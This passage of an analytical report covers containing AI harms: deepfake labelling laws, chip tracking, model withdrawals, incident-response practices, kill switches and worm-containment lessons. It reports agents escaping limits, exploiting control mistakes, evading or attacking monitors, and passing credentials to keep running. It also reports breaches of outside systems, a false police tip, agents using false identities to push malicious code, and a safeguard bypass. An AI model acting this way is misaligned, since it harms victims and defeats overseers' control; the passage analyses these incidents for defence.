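There is little public evidence on compliance. Newsroom America reports that the FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites when enforcement began. The letters show that the FTC expected problems, but not how many requests platforms receive or meet on time. In Europe, Rijsbosch and colleagues found that Instagram had removed or demoted 99.97% of the synthetic media it reported acting on between January 2025 and September 2026. That figure excludes everything Instagram took no action on, so it is not a success rate. Platforms that remove pictures quickly will also sometimes remove lawful ones.

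Hash matching also fails if the same person makes a new fake from the same holiday photograph, because the new image has a different hash. The woman then has to start again.

### What the EU and China require

European law puts the main duty on the companies that make generators. Under Article 50 of the EU AI Act, they have had to add machine-readable marks to AI-made content since 2 August 2026. Rijsbosch and colleagues describe a four-month grace period, now ended, for systems already on the market. The operator who makes a deepfake must also disclose it visibly, unless they are acting in a purely personal capacity. Many people who post deepfakes on social media could claim this exemption.

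Social networks come under a different European law, the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest ones to reduce serious risks. The act lists prominent labels as one way to do this but doesn't strictly require them. This leaves a gap between the two laws, because a generator can mark an image correctly and a platform can then remove the mark and show no label.

China's rules cover both the services that generate AI content and the platforms that distribute it. Since 1 September 2025, generators have had to add a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata identifying the company that produced the content. Platforms must check for the hidden label and, if they find it, tell viewers that the content is AI-made. If the hidden label is missing, they label the content as possibly AI-made when the person posting it says AI was involved, and as suspected AI-made when only their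 own detection suggests it. A generator may leave off the visible label at a customer's request, but it must then keep a record of the request for at least six months, which investigators can consult if an unlabelled fake causes harm.

The Chinese rules are better suited to tracing, but they also give the authorities more information about who made what. None of the audits above tested platforms inside China, so they can't show whether the stricter duty leads to better labelling.

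Wrong AI labels are hard to correct on almost all platforms. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platform policies, found only two companies, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let people appeal when their own work was labelled as AI-made.

### Recognising a copied or altered model

Removing a deepfake does nothing to the model that made it. If the model is open-weight, thousands of people may have copies, and many will have modified theirs.

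An unchanged copy of a model is easy to recognise. Hugging Face publishes an exact hash of every large model file on its site, so a host can check an upload against a list of known hashes, just as a platform checks a photograph. But developers often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on new examples. This slightly changes many of its parameters, so the hash no longer matches.

The simplest way to identify which model was altered is to rely on the uploader's description. Hugging Face lets uploaders name the model they started from, and many do because it helps others find their work, but someone who wants to hide the origin can leave the field blank.

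A better way is to compare the parameters themselves. Training starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with nearly unrelated parameters even if they have the same design and learned from the same text. Fine-tuning usually moves the parameters only a short way from where they were. If one lists the parameters of two models in the same order, as lists a and b, a standard measure of how alike they are is

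similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

where a · b multiplies the two lists item by item and adds up the results, and |a| and |b| are their lengths as vectors. The result is close to 1 for a model and its fine-tuned descendant and close to 0 for models trained separately.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a statistical test in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. They tested all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair. Because someone can disguise a model to defeat a simple comparison of parameters, they also built a test that compares the models' internal activity. This second test withstood the disguises they tried, but it does not give an exact probability of error.

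Both tests require the model's file, but investigators see only the model's answers when an operator runs it behind a website. They can compare its answers to unusual questions with those of known models, but this is weaker evidence. A model trained on another model's answers is even harder to trace, because its parameters aren't copied from that model.

### What a hosting site can withdraw

Stable Diffusion 1.5 shows how little withdrawing a model can achieve once it is popular. Runway published this open-weight image generator on Hugging Face in October 2022, and it became a common starting point for models that make sexual images. In December 2023, Stanford researchers reported that a public dataset used to train it contained images of child sexual abuse. They recommended that, where feasible, sites stop distributing versions that lacked added safeguards.

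Runway deleted the model from its Hugging Face page in August 2024 and gave no public explanation. By then people had downloaded it millions of times. Other users soon reposted the files on the site under a different account, openly labelled as a mirror. Software that fetched the model from Runway's page stopped working until its developers changed the address. For a while, the withdrawal probably inconvenienced ordinary developers more than anyone who had already saved the file to make abusive images.

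A hosting site can take down a model's page, block further downloads, refuse uploads that match a known file and stop running the model on its own computers. It can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, because the files run without an internet connection and the site has no record of where people pass them on.

Removing a harmful model works better when the host acts early. If 1,000 people download the model every day, 2,000 people will have a copy after two days and 30,000 after a month. Any of them can still upload it elsewhere after the host removes it.

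In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models of real people under pressure from payment companies. Most of these were small add-on files that let a general model generate one person's face. In July the news site 404 Media found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, where users had moved them in an organised effort. Hosts could have prevented much of this by sharing hashes of the banned files, as platforms do with intimate pictures, since many of the re-uploads were presumably exact copies. A shared list would not stop people from swapping the files privately.

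### Customer checks and large computing jobs

Running or training a very large model takes many specialised chips, and most people who need them rent them, so the cloud companies that own the chips can ask who their customers are. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposed reporting requirement was based on an executive order that President Trump revoked a year later, before the proposal had become a final rule.

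Export rules have since created a new reason to check whom a data centre serves. In November 2026 the department introduced restrictions meant to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad they are not allowed to buy. eTeknix's *NVIDIA Requires Cloud AI Providers to Reveal GPU Locations* reports that the rule requires a licence to ship advanced AI chips to any data centre that serves customers in barred countries. A data centre can't honestly apply for a licence without knowing who its customers are. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department explicit authority over such rentals.

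Customers can evade these checks in the same ways they evade a model provider's. A company that wants forbidden chips can rent them through a respectable-looking firm in Singapore, much as the dating-app studio used resellers. The cloud company would then verify the firm's name instead of the real user's, but it could still notice that a supposedly small firm was renting an enormous number of chips.

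Rules on reporting large jobs use this sort of evidence. The EU requires any developer whose model reaches 10²⁵ calculations in training to notify the European Commission within two weeks. California's SB 53 applies above 10²⁶. To see what such numbers mean in practice, suppose a data-centre chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations per second. Reaching 10²⁶ takes

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

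or 30,000 chips running for more than three months. A cloud company can hardly overlook a job of that size, and it can measure the job without reading the customer's data. But the EU and California place the duty on the developer, so a developer who wants to hide a training run has to be caught some other way. One who divided the work among several cloud companies would be harder to catch, though also slower, because training usually needs very fast connections between chips.

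### Working out where a chip is

Chips can also disappear after someone lawfully buys them. US lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smugglers from moving advanced chips to China. As drafted, the act would let the government rely on inspections, statements from companies or signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

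Signals from the chip can reveal its location because nothing travels faster than light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the exchange. The signal has to go there and back, so

maximum distance = round-trip time × signal speed ÷ 2

Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, and a signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km. If the server receives an answer 5 milliseconds after sending its request, that time covers the trip in both directions, so the chip is at most 750 km away, or about 500 km if the signal travelled over fibre.

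Suppose a chip is supposed to be in Singapore, and a server there times its replies. The round trip to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away in southern China, would take at least 17 milliseconds at the speed of light and about 26 through a perfectly straight fibre, so a reply within 5 milliseconds rules out Shenzhen. The chip could still be in Malaysia, much of which is within 500 km, the farthest a signal could travel through fibre and return in that time. Servers in several cities would each set their own distance limit, and the chip must be in the area where all those limits overlap.

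The calculation gives only an upper limit on the chip's distance. A slow answer may come from a distant chip or from a nearby one on a congested line, so it shouldn't count as proof of smuggling. Repeating the test and keeping the fastest answer helps. The time the chip takes to sign also matters, because 20 extra milliseconds would add 3,000 km to the limit, enough that Shenzhen could no longer be ruled out. A smuggler can delay an answer but can't make it travel faster than light. But the secret key has to stay inside the chip, or another device in Singapore could answer in its place.

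Nvidia, which makes most of these chips, already has a tool that uses this principle. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software uses server data and signal delays to judge whether chips are where they should be. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use the software if they are outside the United States.

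The software covers more than 100,000 chips. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that this figure gives some indication of adoption but not of how many smuggled chips the software has found. Nvidia has not said when the requirement begins or exactly how auditors will verify locations. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery but has not announced penalties for customers who refuse.

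Until recently, people disputed whether chip tracking could work at all. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the act, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do it. He had nothing in writing, but Nvidia's announcement later that month makes his account easier to believe.

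The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. It is not yet law, but Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on 3 December 2026 the last of the lawmakers whose approval it needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act will probably pass too. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Trump administration had not endorsed it.

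### Harms that need little computing power

Knowing where a chip is doesn't reveal who is using it or for what. The larger problem is that much of the harm from AI can be done without such a chip. A gaming computer can make a deepfake in seconds. A single data-centre chip does about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ calculations in a day, which is about one three-millionth of the 10²⁶ threshold but more than enough to train an image model to reproduce one woman's face. Cloning voices for telephone scams and writing fraudulent messages with a small open-weight model require similarly modest equipment.

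Operators can also get around these controls by using hosted models. The dating studio used Anthropic's service, so it needed no advanced chips of its own. Anyone checking the chips behind that service would have found them running ordinary workloads in an approved data centre.

Hardware controls are more promising for the largest models. Someone who obtained a copy of one would probably need several data-centre chips to run a single agent well, and thousands to run a large population of agents. Chip tracking and customer checks might expose an operation that could not be caught through watermarks or hosting sites, provided that the chips were new enough to support tracking and someone acted on the warning.

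## Suspending accounts, agents and models at the provider

A company that hosts a model controls the hardware the model runs on, so it doesn't have to find that hardware. It can refuse the next request from one account, or from everyone. But the same model answers millions of harmless requests, so the hard part is stopping the harmful use without stopping much else.

The idea of preparing a graded set of responses, from limiting particular users to shutting a model down, comes from *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023). The paper recommended that developers keep control over access to their models, have a dedicated team plan these corrections, and tell customers clearly beforehand that corrections may be used. The framework does not cover open-weight models. Companies have since used most of these measures, and in 2026 the US government forced one company to use the most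 drastic.

### From one tool to a whole model

| Measure | Usual trigger | Who decides | Time to take effect | What lawful users lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit a tool | One tool is causing the harm | Provider or operator | Minutes | That tool, such as web browsing |
| Revoke credentials | An agent misused its access, or someone stole a key | Whoever issued the credentials | Seconds to hours | Any work that relies on the same credentials |
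| Suspend an account | Evidence of misuse | Provider's safety team | Minutes | All access, for everyone who shares the account |
| Restrict a capability | Many accounts can misuse the model in the same way | Provider | Hours for a crude block, weeks for a good filter | Legitimate work that resembles the misuse |
| Roll back a version | An update behaves worse than the version before it | Provider's managers | About a day | The update's improvements |
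| Withdraw a model | Narrower measures are not enough, or a government orders it | Provider's leaders or a government | Hours | The model and everything built on it |

The times are rough, and they start when someone decides to act. Finding the problem usually takes much longer.

In July 2023, OpenAI switched off ChatGPT's web browsing because it could show users the full text of pages against their owners' wishes. The chatbot stayed available, and browsing returned in late September. An operator can be more selective and block a single action. ETN's *Tekoälyagentin tappokytkin on vasta viimeinen keino* describes a method from the security company Check Point that compares each action an agent plans with its assigned task, blocks dangerous actions and suggests a safe alternative. In Check Point's own experiments, this prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and agents finished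 their tasks almost as often as they did with no protection. Nobody has reported comparable results from a commercial product.

Suspending an account may cut off one fraudster or a company with 10,000 staff. It also may not keep the user out for long, as the reseller of US models that Anthropic banned in May 2026 was back within days.

In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from making any pictures of people after it had produced historically inaccurate ones. Google began to restore the feature in August. For those six months, the restriction also blocked harmless requests, such as one for a picture of a birthday party.

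Providers can also combine measures. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. Two days later it changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the problem. The next day it began returning users to the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. A provider can roll back an update this way only if it keeps the old version ready to run, and the rollback brings back any faults the update had fixed.

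### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

The best-documented withdrawal of a whole model is that of Claude Fable 5, which began three days after the model's launch. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 (Happy Mag, *Anthropic's most powerful AI is back after an 18-day shutdown*). *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale* (Schenck, 2026) describes it as essentially a locked-down version of Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking abilities that Anthropic offered only to selected organisations. After the release, researchers at Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

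On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. The Geek's *Claude Fable 5 возвращается* reports that the ban extended to Anthropic's own foreign employees and that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality that fast, so it cut off everyone. Americans could have kept their access if Anthropic had already collected proof of nationality from all its users.

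The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 began to return the next day. Mythos 5 also returned, again only for selected partners. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait for their cloud provider to restore it.

One condition of the return was a new classifier. According to Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back*, Anthropic says it blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Users are told when it blocks a request, and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. As for the other conditions, Politico, as relayed by The Geek, reports that Anthropic agreed to do more to detect risks, to cooperate with the government on new releases, and to report malicious activity. Lupa.cz's *Anthropic znovu zpřístupnil Fable a Mythos* adds that US agencies will get early access to future models that could affect national security, to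 check the safeguards before release.

It is doubtful whether the withdrawal prevented much harm. Anthropic says that accounts of the bypass were exaggerated, and that less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws. It acknowledges that Fable 5 once wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, but says every model it tested could do the same. If so, an attacker could have used another model during those 18 days. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and covered only the flaws in the report. The government may have feared that the same bypass would unlock abilities the other models lacked.

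The harm to users is clearer. Rambler's *Пользователи оказались недовольны возвращением ИИ Fable 5* (2026) reports that subscribers had expected two weeks of access at no extra charge and got about ten days, the last seven with half the usual weekly allowance. The model was so new that few businesses can have depended on it. Withdrawing a model that hospitals or banks had used for a year would do far more damage.

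Montti (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*, warned that the classifier might also block legitimate requests, and Anthropic expects this to happen with some coding and debugging. Even so, the classifier is much less disruptive than withdrawing the model. If it wrongly diverted 2% of legitimate requests (a figure invented for illustration), it would take 18 ÷ 0.02 = 900 days at a constant level of use to affect as many requests as the 18-day withdrawal did. The people affected would also still get an answer from the weaker model.

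In June, Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious a bypass was, and users lost access while they settled it. Anthropic has since proposed working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating bypasses, so that companies and governments can decide how urgently to respond.

### The European Commission's power over models

The US government used export controls, which are meant to keep technology from foreigners and are poorly suited to a fault that any user could exploit. The EU AI Act gives the European Commission a power designed for the purpose. The Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model and test the model. Where necessary, it can then ask the developer to meet its legal duties, to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. This is formally a request, but a developer that refuses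 can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Before making such a request, the Commission can open a dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers adequate commitments, the Commission can make them binding and take no further action. This gives the developer a chance to show that a filter would be enough before its users lose the model. The drawback is that testing a model and negotiating over the results would probably take weeks.

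These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. There is no public sign that the Commission has used them to restrict a model, but four months is too short to conclude that it won't. Restrictions would be less effective for open-weight models, because the Commission can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

### What three US agencies recommended in October 2026

Agents can also do harm before a company releases the model behind them, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for that stage. The document uses "super intelligence" (SI) to mean AI because, according to ExecutiveGov, a recent executive order told federal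 agencies to use the new term in official communications.

An "SI control incident" is an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that break the limits an operator has set on their task or on human oversight. A near-miss is an event that creates a foreseeable risk of such an incident. An agent told only to compare prices causes a control incident if it makes a large purchase, even if no hacking is involved. The Hugging Face attack was both a control incident, because an AI system was its source, and a cybersecurity incident, because a computer system was its target.

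An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. If a company's agent chooses to buy 500 gift cards as a shortcut to its goal, that is a control incident. If it buys them because it followed an instruction a thief hid on a web page, it isn't, although the company loses the same money. The distinction helps in choosing a remedy, because the first case calls for changes to the agent and its limits, and the second for better protection against attackers. It is less useful in the first hour, when nobody knows which case it is. The definition is also unclear about agents that pick up a plan from one another, because a note from another agent is not an instruction from the operator but isn't obviously an attack either.

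The ten practices follow the course of an incident.

**Preparation.** Developers should give agents only the access their task requires and let them communicate only through intended channels. Any necessary internet traffic should go through a monitored gateway, preferably only to a fixed list of permitted sites. The agencies tell developers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in these controls. They also recommend severity scores, drills, and a way for outsiders to report that an agent has reached them.

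According to the National Law Review, developers should monitor the model, the software around it, the computer it runs on and the network, and keep agents away from the monitors and logs. They should also place canaries where agents should never be able to reach them, so that any contact with one reveals an escape. Monitors are often AI models themselves, so developers should treat an agent's output as a possible attack on the monitor that reads it.

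The company should stop the affected agents automatically, pause similar ones and revoke the credentials they used. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* says the company's shutdown policy should also cover cases where monitors fail or are tampered with. Investigators need to keep the model's parameters, the logs and records of any actions that controls rejected. Humans should verify the key facts, and models from a different family should cross-check them, to help guard against the bias that GPT-5.6 Sol showed in the Hugging Face investigation.

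Developers should verify containment before they restart anything. They should notify everyone whose systems the agents compromised, including those the agents used only to reach the final target. After meeting their legal duties, they should voluntarily share details with NIST and the NSA and, where appropriate, inform the public as early as feasible.

National Law Review expects these practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, which would give them some force even though they are voluntary. The practices mainly address companies that train or test highly capable agents, and the agencies say only that the practices "may also apply" to companies that deploy them. The 2023 framework is still more suitable for agents already serving customers. MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to update its general incident response guide but has set no deadlines. One part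 would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and another might cover misuse and malfunction.

### The victims outside the laboratory

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* argues that the practices neglect third parties. An executive at Mitiga, a security firm, wrote the article, so he has a commercial interest in the advice he gives potential victims. He counts roughly 30 incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026. About half reached an outside party, and none of those parties was training or testing an agent at the time.

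The practices tell developers to warn victims, so the complaint is that they give victims themselves no guidance. This matters because warnings have come late. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agents breached a government health portal, and Google took about four months to confirm that Gemini had breached three companies. A false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. Many companies delete their logs after 90 days. With that limit, the Australians would have had six days left to save their logs, and the three companies would have been about a month too late.

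Another gap concerns incidents that cross borders. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* calls for a common record of agent failures and near-misses that companies and countries could exchange. It describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents took unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 runs (8%). In one near-miss, an agent used false identities to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused. The institute had allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards, so the 8% is not a failure rate for products on sale, though the near-miss would still interest anyone who maintains public software.

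### Why stopping one machine may not stop an agent

The TechRadar article also objects that the monitoring practices leave out credentials, which an agent uses to act on other systems. An agent is a model plus a program that connects it to tools and accounts. Suppose a company's agent runs on one server and has access to email, a code repository, a cloud account and a payment service. Shutting down the server stops that copy of the agent, but the agent may already have scheduled a job in the cloud account or passed its access to another agent, and both can continue without the server.

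Revoking the credentials deals with this, though not always immediately. Many services accept a signed access token until it expires, without checking with the issuer that it is still valid. If tokens last an hour and the company only stops renewing them, the holder can keep using one for up to an hour, or half an hour on average. Shorter lifetimes reduce this delay, but then a brief fault in the token-issuing system can interrupt every agent.

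More than 400 people discussed such problems at a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026. According to ExecutiveGov, they concluded that isolating a single host may not be enough, because agents can reach many connected services. They called for "authorization-scoped containment", which means cutting an agent off from everything it has permission to use, wherever those services run. To do this quickly, a company needs an up-to-date list of each agent's permissions. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a product based on the same principle. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, it can halt a single request, session or agent, or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft claims the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but Axios mentions no independent test.

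No single company can revoke all of an agent's access. The provider can cancel access to the model, the operator can cancel the keys it issued to the agent, and an outside victim has to cancel any access the agent obtained to its systems. The US practices ask developers to revoke only the credentials they control. Workshop participants therefore wanted contracts to specify when vendors must report an incident and what evidence they must provide. Someone also has to look for what the agent left behind, such as published software or notes for other agents.

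### Automatic shutdown

These steps take time if people have to approve each one. OpenAI, for example, sets a 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm. Axios reports that the company's goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would remove that wait.

An automatic shutdown can act only on what its monitor detects. Anthropic tested its monitoring in connection with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, using 40 simulated attacks and ten trials. The monitors never caught 20 of the attacks and caught only eight every time. Axios gives the detection rate as 50%, but this counts an attack as caught if the monitors detected it in even one trial. If each attack went through all ten trials, the monitors caught between 23% and 47% of the 400 attempts, so a shutdown connected to them would have failed to trigger in most cases. The testers had designed these attacks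 to be hard to spot, and Anthropic may have improved its monitors since. METR, which helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, also spent three weeks attacking the system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

A false alarm can also do damage, because an agent stopped halfway through moving a company's database may leave the database unusable. Check Point warns, according to ETN, that users will try to get around security controls that interrupt their work too readily. It recommends stopping an agent immediately and automatically if an attacker has hijacked it. It prefers to redirect an agent that is pursuing its task too persistently, which it considers the more common case. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) warns that organisations that can't see how far an incident extends may suspend far too much.

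How reliable an alarm must be depends on what a mistaken stop would cost. If c is the cost of stopping a harmless agent, h the harm that stopping a dangerous one prevents, and p the chance that the alarm is correct, an automatic stop is worthwhile when

p > c ÷ (c + h)

Suppose acting on a correct alarm would prevent $50,000 of harm. A brief pause that costs $500 in lost work is worthwhile if at least 1% of alarms are correct. If stopping the agent would ruin a job worth $10,000, at least 17% or so must be correct to justify it. Few detectors reach 17% on a first alarm when the harm is rare. A provider could reasonably let an automated system pause an agent for a few minutes on weak evidence, and have a person decide on any action that is costly to undo.

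### What must be true before a system returns

The provider needs evidence that something has changed before it restarts a suspended agent, because the agent will be just as likely to misbehave after a wait. Quarantine is different. A person exposed to an infection can leave after a set number of days because the infection would have appeared by then.

The October practices describe what this evidence should include. The company rebuilds the agent's software from verified copies, fixes or reports the weaknesses the agent exploited, and checks that monitors, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work. It then tests whether the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's original actions. Senior leaders should allow a restart only if they accept the remaining risk, and the company should record that decision. OpenAI did much less before it resumed testing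 in July 2026, and its agents soon built another message board.

Replaying an incident tests one known route, and an agent may find another. Fresh test runs can help, but ruling out a rare failure takes many of them. If an unfixed agent breaks its limits in one run out of 1,000, there is a 90% chance that 100 test runs will show no failure. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 runs without a failure. The runs must also resemble real use. At Hugging Face the trouble came from agents with impossible tasks, so a test with only solvable tasks could have missed it.

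If the incident happened during a model's training, the developer also has to correct the model carefully. Training that penalises an agent only when a monitor catches it misbehaving may teach the agent to avoid the monitor. National Law Review notes that the agencies ask for recovery procedures that neither reinforce the bad behaviour nor make it harder to detect later.

The evidence needed to restore an account depends on why it was suspended. A business whose key was stolen can return once it has replaced the key and checked what the thief did. A user suspended for apparent misuse has to appeal. After a vendor says it has fixed an agent, a TechRadar article advises customers to confirm that their own monitors would have caught the incident and to review every permission before switching the agent back on.

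Organisations should also make sure that they could stop their agents again. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation orders its agents to stop and then checks that they have lost access and stopped all activity. It should run the drill with the agents working as a team, because an agent that stops when tested alone may have handed its task to another.

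## Isolating AI systems through networks and infrastructure

An AI provider can shut down only the systems it hosts, which excludes open-weight models on private hardware, and it may refuse to act. Other companies still have some control in these cases. An internet service provider (ISP) carries the system's traffic, a hosting company may own its server, and a utility supplies the power.

Hardly anyone has used these controls against AI agents, but defenders have decades of experience in using them against malicious software.

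### How fast network filters must act

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another over a network. On 19 July 2001, a worm called Code-Red began to spread through a flaw in Microsoft's web-server software and infected almost 360,000 computers within 14 hours. Fixing the flaw on most of them took sixteen days. Two years later, in *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated similar outbreaks to learn how quickly network filters would have to react and how many networks would have to use them.

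One study compared two kinds of filter for containing a computer worm. Blacklisting drops all traffic from computers known to be infected. Content filtering drops any traffic that contains the worm's signature, whoever sends it. A filter passed if, in 95% of simulated outbreaks, no more than 1% of vulnerable computers had caught the worm after 24 hours. With filters everywhere, blacklisting passed only if it blocked each infected computer within 20 minutes, whereas content filtering could start up to two hours after the outbreak began.

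The 20-minute limit follows from the worm's reproduction number. Each infected computer tried ten random addresses a second, and 360,000 of about 4.3 billion possible addresses were vulnerable. It therefore found a vulnerable computer at a rate of

10 × 360,000 ÷ 4.3 billion ≈ 0.00084 per second

or about one every 20 minutes. If defenders block it sooner than that, it infects fewer than one other computer on average, so the spread dies out. A content filter has more time because one signature stops every copy at once.

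Faster worms leave much less time to respond. To keep infections to 10% when a worm tried 100 addresses a second, blacklisting had to take effect within 3 minutes and content filtering within 18 minutes. At 1,000 addresses a second, even content filtering had to take effect within about two minutes.

Moore and colleagues then tested filtering by only some networks, using a map of the internet's routes on the day of the outbreak. They assumed a worm as fast as Code-Red and content filters that took two hours to react. When customers on three-quarters of the internet's networks filtered traffic at their own borders, the worm still reached more than a quarter of vulnerable computers. When only the 40 best-connected ISPs filtered everything that crossed their networks, it reached fewer than 5%. Filtering at large ISPs is effective because they carry traffic between other networks.

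But even the top 100 ISPs could not keep a worm ten times as fast as Code-Red from infecting at least 18% of vulnerable computers, however quickly they reacted, because about 1% of the paths between those computers did not cross their networks. By the calculation above, a worm of that speed confined to 1% of paths would still double about every 2.3 hours and grow more than a thousandfold in a day.

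### From worms to agents

Blocking an agent's account or address is like blacklisting, because defenders have to repeat it for every new agent. Defenders could instead block the message that recruits agents, which is like content filtering, the method that worked better in the simulations. However, content filtering depends on every copy looking the same. Moore and colleagues point out that it does no better than blacklisting if a worm rewrites itself for each new computer, and agents can easily reword a message. Most internet traffic is also encrypted now, so ISPs can no longer read much of what a worm filter would have checked in 2003. The company that hosts the model or the message board is better placed to filter by content.

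The size of AI models helps defenders by slowing the spread of an agent that carries its own model. The Code-Red worm was only a few kilobytes long. A 500-gigabyte model would take about 67 minutes to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, and the receiving computer would need powerful chips to run it. An agent that uses a hosted model only has to copy a small program and an access key, so it could spread as fast as a worm, but the model's provider can stop it.

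### Quarantining infected customers

ISPs can also isolate a computer that is already infected. The best evidence on how well this works comes from Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*. They studied Mirai, malware that takes over internet-connected devices such as cameras and home routers. About 88% of the infected addresses they observed worldwide were on home broadband networks, so an ISP was often the only company that could identify the owner.

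Researchers worked with a European ISP that had several million customers. When a security organisation reported an infection, the ISP moved the customer's whole connection into a "walled garden" that allowed access to only 41 sites, including online banks, webmail and a forum for elderly people. Customers who tried to visit any other site saw a page explaining the problem. The ISP called this quarantine, although strictly it is isolation. Customers could leave by filling in a form about what they had done, by asking staff for help, or by waiting 30 days. Anyone quarantined twice within 30 days could no longer use the form to leave.

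The study followed 220 customers. In its second part, a trial that began in November 2017, the researchers randomly assigned customers to quarantine in the walled garden, an email or no notice. Within 14 days, 92% of the quarantined customers were free of the infection. The emails had no observable effect.

Infections also disappeared in 58 to 74% of cases where nobody told the customer about them, probably because Mirai does not survive a restart. Quarantine therefore raised the cleanup rate by between 18 and 34 percentage points. Only 5% of the customers who got rid of Mirai were reinfected in the next five months, even though similar devices in the researchers' lab were reinfected within minutes. The researchers could not explain the difference. Many customers had tried to clean a camera or router by running antivirus software on their PC.

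The ISP's main limitation was finding infected customers. The researchers detected more of them by monitoring a large block of unused internet addresses, which recorded Mirai's attempts to spread. They found about 150 infected addresses a day on the ISP's network, while the reports the ISP relied on included only about a tenth of them. The ISP also never quarantined business customers or customers of its cheaper brand. Noroozian's *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware* describes the approach as effective but costly. The ISP pays for the help desk and annoys its customers, while most of the benefit goes to people whom the infected devices would have attacked.

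A walled garden could work for a family whose computer runs an agent that a stranger installed, because the family wants the agent gone. Restarting the computer might not remove it, since an agent can save its instructions to disk. An operator who runs a harmful agent on purpose would fill in the walled garden's release form and keep running the agent.

### Conficker and Emotet

Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, infected millions of Windows computers. Each day the infected computers looked for new instructions at a list of domain names that the worm calculated from the date. Security companies and domain registries worked out the names in advance and registered or blocked them, which cut the worm's operators off from the infected computers. A later version could generate 50,000 names a day, so blocking them required the help of registries in more than a hundred countries and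 territories.

The worm stayed on the computers. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, a 2015 study that Noroozian cites, found nearly a million still infected six years later. National centres set up to help people clean their computers had made no visible difference. The leftover infections did little harm by themselves, because the worm had no instructions to carry out. An agent with its own model might be more dangerous in the same position, because it can decide what to do next without contacting anyone.

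Emotet was a network of infected computers that criminals used to install other malicious software. In January 2021, police from eight countries took over its servers and redirected the infected computers to servers of their own. They sent those computers an update that removed Emotet that April. This was much more thorough than the response to Conficker, yet Emotet was back in November. Its operators rebuilt it with help from another criminal network, TrickBot, which installed a new version on computers it already controlled.

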